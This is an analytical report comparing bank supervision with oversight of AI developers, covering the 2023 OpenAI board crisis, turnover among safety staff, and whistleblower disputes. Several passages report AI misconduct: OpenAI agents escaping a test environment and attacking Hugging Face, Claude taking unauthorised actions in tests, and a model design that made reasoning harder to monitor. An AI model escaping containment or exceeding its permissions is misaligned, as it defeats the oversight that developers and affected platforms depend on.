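| Executives' complaints about Altman | Murati and Sutskever; independent directors by autumn | Private interviews with senior staff |
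| Discussions about removing Toner | Altman, Sutskever and possibly others | Correspondence between directors |

These matters fall under several factors in the 1996 management rating, including the accuracy and timeliness of information, the influence of a dominant individual and the avoidance of self-dealing. The case resembles that of Silicon Valley Bank, where reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew the bank had breached its interest rate limits. In both cases, a supervisor could have compared what managers knew with what was in the directors' papers.

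An examiner could also have done the checking that the board skipped. Kwon could have said in an interview whether he had cleared the model, and the company's emails might have confirmed his answer. Executives might have been willing to talk, since Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for a year and had discussed it with Murati. But Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. An examiner who could not protect staff from retaliation might have heard nothing.

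Succession was another weak point. The board's chosen interim chief executive soon moved to rehire the man she had replaced. A supervisor could have asked to see an emergency succession plan and asked whether the directors had tested it with the executives it depended on. Under the FFIEC's May 2026 proposal, bank examiners would normally stop considering succession. They would also usually need to find a material financial risk before giving management a 3. An examiner applying that test to OpenAI in October 2023 would have struggled to justify a 3, although the company came close to losing nearly all of its staff a month later.

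### Whether the board was doing its job

The case for the board is that OpenAI's nonprofit directors existed to oversee a commercial company on behalf of the public, and they could not do that if the chief executive misled them. Two of his most senior colleagues had complained to them, and the directors had themselves learned about important events late. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reported that one of the former directors still described the problem in those terms years later. On this view, the directors used their power for its intended purpose and lost because employees and investors had more leverage.

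The case against the directors is that a weak board turned a management dispute into a threat to the company's survival. It rests mostly on how they removed Altman. They relied on secondhand evidence, did not hear his side, and gave the public a one-sentence reason that they did not back up. They had no successor who would stay in the job, misjudged how the staff would react, and within a day or two were considering a merger with a competitor. Toner was also in conflict with Altman over her board seat. An experienced board might have commissioned an investigation first, or required Altman to report certain decisions and dismissed him if he failed to.

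The two arguments are mostly compatible. The directors may have been right about Altman's candour and still have handled his removal badly. The reversal is weak evidence about whether they were right, because a board that was right but had little support would have backed down under the same pressure as one that was wrong. The staff letter and the reinstatement show that the board's legal power to dismiss the chief executive was weaker in practice than on paper.

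A hypothetical calculation shows why the dismissal is weak evidence on its own. Suppose that boards dismiss the chief executive in this way at 10 of every 100 companies where he is misleading them, and at 2 of every 100 where he is not. The likelihood ratio is:

0.10 ÷ 0.02 = 5

The dismissal would then be moderately good evidence of a candour problem. But a chief executive who controls what directors hear may be hard to catch. If boards act at only 2 of every 100 companies with a misleading chief executive, the ratio becomes:

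0.02 ÷ 0.02 = 1

In that case the dismissal would not favour either explanation. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures for AI developers, which are few and have had few crises like this one. The same reasoning applies to a company whose board never has a public dispute. Its directors may be satisfied for good reasons, or they may be unaware that they lack information.

The ambiguity would affect a bank examiner's choice of remedy more than the grade. The management rating covers directors and executives together, so either a chief executive who withheld information or a board that could not handle a dismissal might justify a 3 or worse. But the supervisor would have to decide whether to press for a new chief executive or a stronger board. OpenAI's changes after the crisis were sensible whichever side was right, and they mostly concerned the board. By March 2024 Altman was a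 director again, alongside three new outside members, and the company had tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and added a board committee on its mission.

### The board since the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, after reaching an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The board of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still has formal authority over the company, but the company has its own board with nearly the same members.

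*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review that campaigners published a year after the deal, counts only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board. One is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher appointed in September 2026 to meet a condition of the agreement. If all 11 voted and a simple majority decided, those two would need the votes of at least four directors with duties to both organisations, so a repeat of 2023 looks less likely. The campaigners regard the overlap as a conflict of interest, with some justification. But it should also make it harder for the company to keep the Foundation's directors uninformed, which was the old board's main complaint.

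The trial also drew attention to Altman's outside investments. According to the *Report Card*, he holds personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. A congressional committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into his dealings before OpenAI goes public. These developments make the old board's wish for fuller information about his interests look more reasonable, but they do not show that he hid them. Executives had disclosed their investment in Helion, an energy company, to the board before a proposed deal with Helion made one director uneasy.

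OpenAI's commercial success since 2023 is also weak evidence about the dismissal. The company was valued at $852 billion by the time of the trial, so keeping Altman did not ruin the business. But good results also helped Silicon Valley Bank keep its management rating at 2 while its risk management was poor. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a serious safety failure, but it came almost three years after the dismissal, under a largely different board. It would support the 2023 directors' decision only if there were evidence that the same habits contributed to it, such as going around safety reviews or withholding information from directors.

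WilmerHale's full findings are probably the most useful missing evidence. Its lawyers had access to the documents and to both sides, and may have established whether particular statements Altman made to the board were false.

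## Departures of safety staff

Rossi wanted bank examiners to count turnover among risk staff. Outsiders can attempt a rough count at AI developers, because researchers often announce their departures on social media. The clearest case is OpenAI in the months after the board crisis, when, by one former colleague's count, nearly half of its long-term safety staff left. Ordinary turnover is a poor explanation for that many exits. A group of departures in February 2026 and a much-publicised resignation from Anthropic that September are weaker evidence about how the companies were run, because few of the people involved both worked on safety and left over a specific failing at their employer.

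### OpenAI in 2024

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had co-led Superalignment, a team meant to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a share of its computing power. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, left on friendlier terms and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Some of the remaining members moved to other groups, where they could do similar work.

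Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, told Goldman (2024) that August that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 were left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names eight others who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. With Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo, that makes 11 names, so most of the roughly 14 departures are probably public.

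Kokotajlo described the staff who left as "individually giving up" rather than acting together. He thought OpenAI was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence and was not ready for it. He also said that staff had found it harder to publish research on the risks, and that the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. He could not speak for everyone who had left. Schulman, who went to Anthropic, said publicly that a lack of support for safety research was not his reason for leaving.

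OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and that rigorous debate about risk was crucial. It had created a safety and security committee in May, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board.

Kokotajlo was not a neutral witness, and his total depends on whom he counted as safety staff. His estimate is still more useful than most press coverage of departures because it includes the size of the group. Ten departures would be routine for a department of 300 but not for a team of 30.

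Counting exits also misses people who leave safety work but stay at the company. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who ran the team tracking catastrophic risks from its models, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the job in 2025 to work on healthcare applications. OpenAI announced neither move at the time. Two changes at the top of a risk function within a year would interest a bank examiner, even though both could have been good for the people concerned.

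### How likely 14 exits would be by chance

To judge whether 14 exits out of 30 is unusual, one needs an ordinary turnover rate. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers, estimated in its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) that 67 percent of OpenAI's hires were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 80 percent at Anthropic. If people leave at a steady yearly rate a, then:

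OpenAI: (1 − a)² = 0.67, so a ≈ 0.18

Anthropic: (1 − a)² = 0.80, so a ≈ 0.11

These rates cover all kinds of staff, and OpenAI's rate may already include some of the exits in question, which would make it too high as a measure of normal turnover.

Suppose that each of the 30 people independently has the same probability p of leaving. The chance that at least 14 leave is:

P(14 or more) = Σ C(30, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)³⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to k = 30

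C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 30. The third rate in the table is a deliberately high assumption.

| Yearly turnover | Expected leavers out of 30 | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (Anthropic's rate) | 3.3 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 18% (OpenAI's rate) | 5.4 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 30% (high assumption) | 9.0 | about 1 in 25 |

The table assumes the exits were spread over a full year, although Kokotajlo was describing roughly the first eight months of 2024, so it overstates the probability that this many people would leave by chance. The result is also fairly robust to errors in his count. If only 12 people had left, the probability of that many exits at 18 percent turnover would still be about 1 in 250.

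One objection is that people noticed this team because so many of its members left. Suppose that observers had been watching ten similar teams for two years each, which gives 20 chances for a cluster to appear. At 30 percent turnover, the probability of at least one cluster this large would be:

1 − (1 − 0.04)²⁰ ≈ 0.56

At 18 percent turnover, it would be about 0.6 percent. So the cluster looks unremarkable only if turnover was very high and observers had many teams to choose from.

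The assumption that people decide independently is harder to defend. Colleagues follow a manager they trust, or start a company together. Suppose the 30 people formed ten groups of three, and each group stayed or left together. At 18 percent turnover, the chance of losing at least five of the ten groups is about 1 in 47, compared with 1 in 3,400 for independent decisions. Kokotajlo's remark that the exits were uncoordinated is evidence against groups this close, but people who worked on the same team must have influenced each other somewhat.

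The employees who left also faced the same events. Employees who sell their shares can afford to leave, so departures may cluster after a share sale even if nobody's opinion of the company has changed. OpenAI was arranging such a sale when the board crisis broke out. Rivals were also hiring, and Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, where they could do similar work, perhaps with colleagues who shared their priorities.

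The cluster of departures is still informative. A rival's offer is more attractive to someone who thinks their employer neglects their work, and the board crisis was a shared event that concerned governance. The calculation is good evidence that something beyond ordinary, independent turnover was happening at OpenAI. Finding out what it was would require interviewing the leavers, comparing their offers and checking whether safety researchers left at a higher rate than other researchers with similar shares and prospects. That last comparison would probably be the most useful, and OpenAI could make it from its personnel records.

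### The departures of February 2026

Within a few days in February 2026, several well-known people left AI companies, some with public warnings. CNN described a wave of researchers and executives raising the alarm as they left, and Tech Brew's *One exit after another* gave a similar account. The departures look less alike when the jobs people held are considered separately from how they left.

| Person or team | Role | What happened | Stated reason or company's explanation |
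|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Head of the Safeguards Research team | Resigned | Felt pressure to set aside what matters most; warned of several connected crises |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Research scientist | Resigned | Feared that advertising in ChatGPT would lead to the manipulation of users |
| Mission Alignment, OpenAI | Seven-person team promoting the company's mission | OpenAI dissolved the team; its leader became "chief futurist" | The leader said its research was wrapping up |
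| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI | Safety executive | OpenAI dismissed her in January | OpenAI alleged sex discrimination, which she denied |
| Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, xAI | Co-founders | Left within about a day of each other | Gave no clear reason; Musk cited a reorganisation |

At least five other people announced that they were leaving xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded. That makes about ten departures in all. Only Sharma was clearly a safety employee who resigned. Beiermeister worked on safety but did not choose to leave, and the reports do not say that the Mission Alignment researchers left OpenAI.

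Sharma wrote in his letter that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The second statement could mean that Anthropic had broken its own rules, or only that it had made compromises he disliked. He gave no example that an outsider could check. Anthropic told CNN it was grateful for his work and pointed out that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. That correction is fair but does not address his complaint.

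Hitzig argued that selling advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs when they thought it had no ulterior motive. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* quotes her as writing that OpenAI's principles might already be eroding as it tried to maximise engagement. OpenAI had said that it would label advertisements and that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers, but she expected the company's incentives to override such promises in time.

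Hitzig's essay would be more useful to a supervisor than Sharma's letter, even though Sharma held the safety post. After reading the essay, an examiner could ask OpenAI who approves changes to the advertising rules, whether anyone's pay depends on engagement, and whether the company tests for manipulation. But Hitzig's warning is mostly a prediction, and her resignation is not evidence that OpenAI had broken the rules.

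Beiermeister had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about protections against child exploitation. OpenAI said that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. If a company dismisses a safety executive for objecting to a product, that is a more serious warning sign than a resignation, because it discourages other employees from speaking up. The dismissal may instead show that the company enforces its rules, if she did discriminate against a colleague. The public facts do not settle which account is true, so adding her to a list of safety departures hides the most important question about the case, which is why she was dismissed.

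The xAI figures also look different as a yearly rate. With Wu and Ba gone, half of the founders remained. xAI launched in July 2023, so the annual rate of loss over about 31 months was:

1 − 0.5^(12/31) ≈ 0.24

A rate of 24 percent is high for founders, who usually hold large stakes, but it is not far above the 18 percent for OpenAI's staff overall. The speed of the last few exits was more unusual. Musk said the reorganisation was meant to speed up growth and had required "parting ways with some people", so some of the exits may not have been voluntary. xAI was also merging with his rocket company, SpaceX, at the time, which could explain departures even if there was no dispute about safety. xAI had let its chatbot, Grok, generate sexual images of women and children without consent for weeks before it stepped in, but that failure is direct evidence about its controls, whatever the reasons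 for the exits.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry. His job had been to make models more capable, though press coverage often grouped him with departing safety researchers.

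Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but believed they had to build superintelligence first because no rival would be as careful.

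He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Giving up those shares makes it more likely that he was sincere, but he still had shares in OpenAI, and he could be sincere and still be wrong. More importantly, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

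His resignation is therefore weak evidence of a failing particular to Anthropic's management. His complaint concerns a situation that all the leading developers share, so it cannot help anyone rank them. A supervisor might pay more attention to Coxon's smaller point in the interview that staff sometimes showed excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which made it easier to justify pushing ahead. An examiner could look for this in the papers that Anthropic's leaders read before they approve a new model.

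Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither company responded immediately to the Associated Press. Anthropic later defended its safeguards as among the industry's strongest, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. On 13 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He also told CBS News that "we need to slow down". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #81* that the heads of other AI companies called for a slowdown too.

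The replies from colleagues who stayed were more informative than Coxon's resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Hubinger was in a better position than Coxon to know, and he had something to lose by saying so. Because he is responsible for the problem he described, his statement resembles what a bank's risk manager might tell an examiner in private.

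The attention each departure received had little to do with seniority. Coxon's post had 169 million views by 13 September, paddo reported. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put Leike's at 6.1 million and Sharma's at roughly 1 million. Leike had been one of the two leaders of OpenAI's main long-term safety team, yet his post drew about one twenty-eighth as many views as Coxon's. Lichtenberg points to growing public opposition to data centres and to the way beliefs can spread through repetition. He notes that this kind of spread can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one.

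News coverage is an unreliable measure of departures. Someone who leaves quietly for another job may never be counted, while one resignation in protest can generate hundreds of articles. More coverage in 2026 than in 2024 could reflect a more worried public rather than more departures. Kokotajlo's method, which started from a known group and counted how many remained, avoids much of this bias.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned the next month and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). His departure is closer to what an examiner would look for, because he worked on safety, left by choice, and was concerned with how such organisations operate. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers that October, in disputed circumstances.

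### Departures of directors, executives and auditors

Researchers know more about departures from public companies because US securities rules make those companies report the important ones. When an auditor resigns, the company must file a notice within four business days, disclose recent disagreements over accounting, and ask the auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's statements. Similar rules cover departures of directors, chief executives and finance chiefs. Researchers can therefore count even the departures that drew little attention, and compare them with what happened next at the company.

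*Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2017) found that after independent directors left unexpectedly, companies performed worse and were more likely to restate their accounts and face shareholder lawsuits. Losing a good director might have caused these problems, so the paper compared these companies with ones whose directors had died. It concluded that the directors who left had more likely seen trouble coming. This is the best support for treating departures as a leading indicator, and it fits the idea that insiders act on soft information before outsiders have it.

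But departures are common at healthy companies too. Desai, Hogan and Wilkins (2006), in *The Reputational Penalty for Aggressive Accounting*, found that 60 percent of companies that restated their earnings lost at least one top manager within 24 months, compared with 35 percent of similar companies. The likelihood ratio is:

0.60 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 1.7

These managers mostly left because the trouble had become public, so the figure does not measure whether departures give early warning. It shows how often top managers leave even without trouble. If departures were also 1.7 times as common before trouble as at other times, one departure would raise the probability of trouble from 5 percent to only about 8 percent.

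*Auditor Resignations* (Shu, 2000) found that auditors resigned more often when a client's legal risk had risen and when the client had become a poor match for the audit firm. An auditor can be sued over a client's false accounts, so its resignation carries some weight as a warning sign. A safety researcher normally faces no such liability and may leave because another laboratory offers more computing power or better colleagues.

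Silicon Valley Bank might have benefited from the departure of its underqualified chief risk officer if it had quickly found a stronger replacement. The long vacancy that followed was the more worrying sign. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a safety team that loses its leader and then shrinks, waits months for a new one or is disbanded. By that standard, the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team is a worse sign about the company than the resignation of either of the team's leaders, although OpenAI let some members continue their work elsewhere.

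Once an AI developer lists its shares, it will have to disclose the departures of its directors and most senior executives, but usually not that of the head of a safety team. The public could still learn of the departures that matter most for safety only from social media posts.

### What low turnover can hide

A company that loses no safety staff may be well run, or its staff may have reasons to stay that are unrelated to safety, such as unvested shares. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and in September 2026 the company was reportedly preparing a listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan. An employee with doubts would have had a strong financial reason to wait. If many people wait and then leave as soon as they can sell, their exits will come late and coincide with a financial event, which makes them harder to interpret.

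Exits also lag behind the judgements that cause them. Kokotajlo had begun to consider leaving before the November 2023 board crisis, but he quit in April 2024 and later regretted not going sooner. For at least five months, his doubts about staying would not have appeared in OpenAI's turnover figures.

Turnover can even fall because the most worried people have already gone. Suppose that a team has 15 members with serious doubts, who leave at a rate of 40 percent a year, and 15 contented ones, who leave at 10 percent. If the company hires nobody, turnover is 25 percent in the first year:

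(0.40 × 15 + 0.10 × 15) ÷ 30 = 0.25

By the third year the figure is about 19 percent because the team has lost more of its doubters, although nothing at the company has improved. Kokotajlo warned of groupthink among those who remained at OpenAI, because the majority's views and the staff's incentives shape what people there consider reasonable.

People may also stay because they think they can do more good inside. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in response to Coxon that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they were. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing development. Counts of departures omit these employees, and a supervisor who interviewed only former staff would miss them.

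Exit counts also leave out new arrivals. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers into its security, reliability and privacy teams after its AI model, Claude, took unauthorised actions during tests in 2026. The company also gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security work. This large shift of staff towards safety came only weeks before Coxon's resignation. But product engineers cannot replace alignment specialists, and the moves may have been temporary, since each reassigned team had a set of security criteria to meet.

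## Whistleblower reports and the treatment of dissent

Employees who have doubts about their company can report them without leaving, and what outsiders learn depends largely on whom they tell. The public rarely hears of an internal report to a manager, a hotline or the board. A regulator or prosecutor who receives a report may be able to demand documents. Anyone can read a public statement, but the employee often has to leave out the confidential details that would let readers check it.

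When a company retaliates against someone for speaking up, by dismissing, demoting or threatening them, that is evidence about its managers. A bank examiner can read the complaints log and interview the people involved, but outsiders who watch AI developers mostly hear about employees who gave up on internal channels or lost their jobs. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI. This may be because of how it treats dissent, or just because so many journalists cover it.

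### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused, said his equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

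Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to cancel equity. Chief executives sign many documents without reading them closely, so the signature does not prove that he knew. OpenAI removed the terms from its exit paperwork and told most former employees that it would not hold them to their promises.

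Many companies ask for silence when they offer severance pay. OpenAI's terms were harsher because they threatened pay that people had already earned. They could also deter criticism even if OpenAI never enforced them, since few people would risk most of their savings to find out whether the company was bluffing.

The agreements also make earlier departures harder to interpret. A researcher who left OpenAI quietly in 2023 may have been content or may have signed one. An examiner could have found the agreements by asking for the standard exit paperwork, without having to judge anyone's motives.

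### The 2024 open letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter on what they called a right to warn. Six of the OpenAI signatories stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that bar criticism over risks
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts
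- support open criticism, as long as people protect trade secrets
- not punish anyone who makes confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would in practice decide when the other channels had failed.

OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said it would keep engaging with governments and others. It also had an anonymous hotline, which meets part of the second request, but a hotline run by the company is of little use to someone who distrusts its leaders.

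The letter contained few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) pointed out that Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one in the accompanying New York Times article. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Kokotajlo's claim also resembles the release of GPT-4 in India before its safety review, which had worried OpenAI's old board, so it may have been better founded than readers could tell at the time.

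A complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was easier to test, because the SEC could settle much of the dispute by reading OpenAI's staff agreements. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of using agreements that made staff give up their right to a reward for reporting violations and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Removing those terms does not address the complaint, which was about access to regulators rather than public criticism.

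### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate that summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

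Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can monitor that text for signs of bad behaviour. On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved performance but made the reasoning less visible. The dispute began when OpenAI investigated the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation. The three researchers OpenAI fired had campaigned inside the company to keep models' reasoning visible and open to outside scrutiny.

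OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 8 October the researchers published a letter to three of the company's internal safety bodies. The next day OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

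The table sets out the main points in dispute.

| Question | OpenAI's position | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information | Balesni believes that they put safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests |
| Korbak's contact with METR | Has not linked the dismissals to METR | OpenAI told him verbally that the way he communicated with METR was the reason; talking to METR was his job |
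| Wang's access to an executive's email | No public details | She had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni's outside contacts | No public details | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| The Astra article | Reportedly suspected the three of passing model designs to an outsider | They were not the source and do not know who was |

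In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood at the time. If OpenAI now punished conduct that had been normal a month earlier, they wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is."

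Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. The last request would take little effort to grant and would help whichever side is right. With written rules, staff would know what is allowed, and the company could more easily defend a later dismissal.

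Some of these contacts do not fit the usual categories of whistleblowing. METR is not a regulator, but OpenAI had invited it in, so at least some of Korbak's contact with it was authorised. A lawyer quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) thought the law probably did not protect disclosures to private safety groups, and withheld judgement on the firings until more facts were known. In banking, the equivalent contact would be with an examiner, who has a legal right to the information.

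### What has emerged since

According to The Wall Street Journal's investigation, published in late October, OpenAI's security team called the researchers into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher then at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. It had reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in chats with him (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

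Disappearing messages are ambiguous evidence of a leak. Someone leaking designs would want to use them, but so would someone discussing a sensitive subject who was worried about hackers or their employer. Sutskever, for instance, said he sent his 2023 memo about Altman by disappearing email because he worried it would leak. Once the messages are gone, OpenAI may be unable to prove that the researchers leaked anything, and the researchers may be unable to clear themselves.

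OpenAI also had reason to worry about its secrets. Free Press Journal noted that weeks earlier, police had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. Details of a model's design could be valuable to a competitor or a foreign government even if the person sharing them only wanted to make AI safer. But OpenAI had let both METR and Redwood in for six days after the Hugging Face attack, so contact with Greenblatt's organisation was not improper in itself. The two accounts could match on most of the facts and differ over how much detail the researchers had to remove before a document was no longer sensitive.

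The public reasons do not fit a single leak very well. By Wang's account, OpenAI told her that the problem was an executive's mailbox, which has no obvious connection with METR or Greenblatt. A broad leak inquiry could have turned up several unrelated breaches, but a company looking for grounds to remove three critics could also have used such an inquiry to find them. OpenAI could make its case more convincing by showing the rules and the evidence to an independent reviewer, even if it could not publish them.

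On 29 October Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions about the dismissals and its security incidents, Constantin reported. They asked what the three dismissed people had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Citing The New York Times, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives allegedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its answer to an earlier letter, on 31 August.

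If that account is right, the earlier warning reflects worse on OpenAI's management than anything yet known about the dismissals. The employees used an internal channel and identified a specific weakness, and executives apparently put the schedule first. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that better monitoring might have helped, although people who build a monitor after an incident know what it has to catch.

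### What reports predict at ordinary companies

Ordinary companies provide better evidence about what internal reports mean, because there are many more of them. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed more than a million internal reports from over 900 US public companies. The data came from NAVEX, which runs hotlines for other businesses. Companies with more internal reports than expected for a firm of their kind later faced fewer lawsuits and lower government fines.

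An increase of one standard deviation in reporting, roughly the difference between an average company and one with distinctly active reporting, was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and with 20.4 percent less paid in settlements.

The reports may not have caused all of this difference, since good managers probably encourage employees to speak up and also avoid lawsuits in other ways. This uncertainty matters less to a supervisor than to a company deciding whether to buy a hotline, because a measure can be a useful sign of good management without causing it.

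A low count can be a bad sign because it depends on two things:

expected reports = number of problems × share that staff report

Suppose that one company has 20 problems and its staff report half of them, while another has 60 problems and its staff report a tenth:

20 × 0.5 = 10 reports

60 × 0.1 = 6 reports

The second company has three times as many problems as the first but fewer reports. If it reassured its staff and they began to report half of the problems, the number of reports would rise to 30 even though nothing had got worse.

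How low is suspicious depends on the size of the workforce. NAVEX's clients typically received about 1.5 reports a year for every 100 employees in the early 2020s. If reports arrive independently, the chance of receiving none in a year is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number:

100 employees: e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22

400 employees: e^(−6) ≈ 0.002

A safety team of 100 could easily go a year without a report, but a company of 400 that receives none in a year probably has a reporting channel that staff don't know about or don't trust. These figures cover every kind of complaint, including many about ordinary workplace conduct, so they are a poor guide to how often staff should report a dangerous model. AI developers could publish counts of their reports by subject and the share that investigators confirmed.

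*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) examines more than 600 US cases of false financial reporting. When a whistleblower was involved, penalties were roughly $90 million higher for the company and more than $50 million higher for the employees responsible, and executives' prison sentences were about two years longer. Regulators also began proceedings sooner.

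Whistleblowers may have been drawn to the worst cases, which would explain part of the difference in penalties. The sample also contains only cases that ended in enforcement, so it cannot show how many tips were wrong. The sample supports the view that insiders help investigators build a case, but it does not provide a likelihood ratio for a new tip.

The hotline results also do not apply to public letters and interviews by staff at AI developers, because more internal reports can mean that staff trust the internal channel, while more public statements may mean that they have stopped trusting it.

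### Why retaliation may be more informative

A supervisor who sees few complaints cannot tell whether a company is healthy or its staff are afraid to complain. Proven retaliation is less ambiguous, because it means managers chose to punish someone for providing information. It also makes later complaint counts less reliable. Hundreds of colleagues may keep quiet after one well-known dismissal, so complaints may fall while the problems remain.

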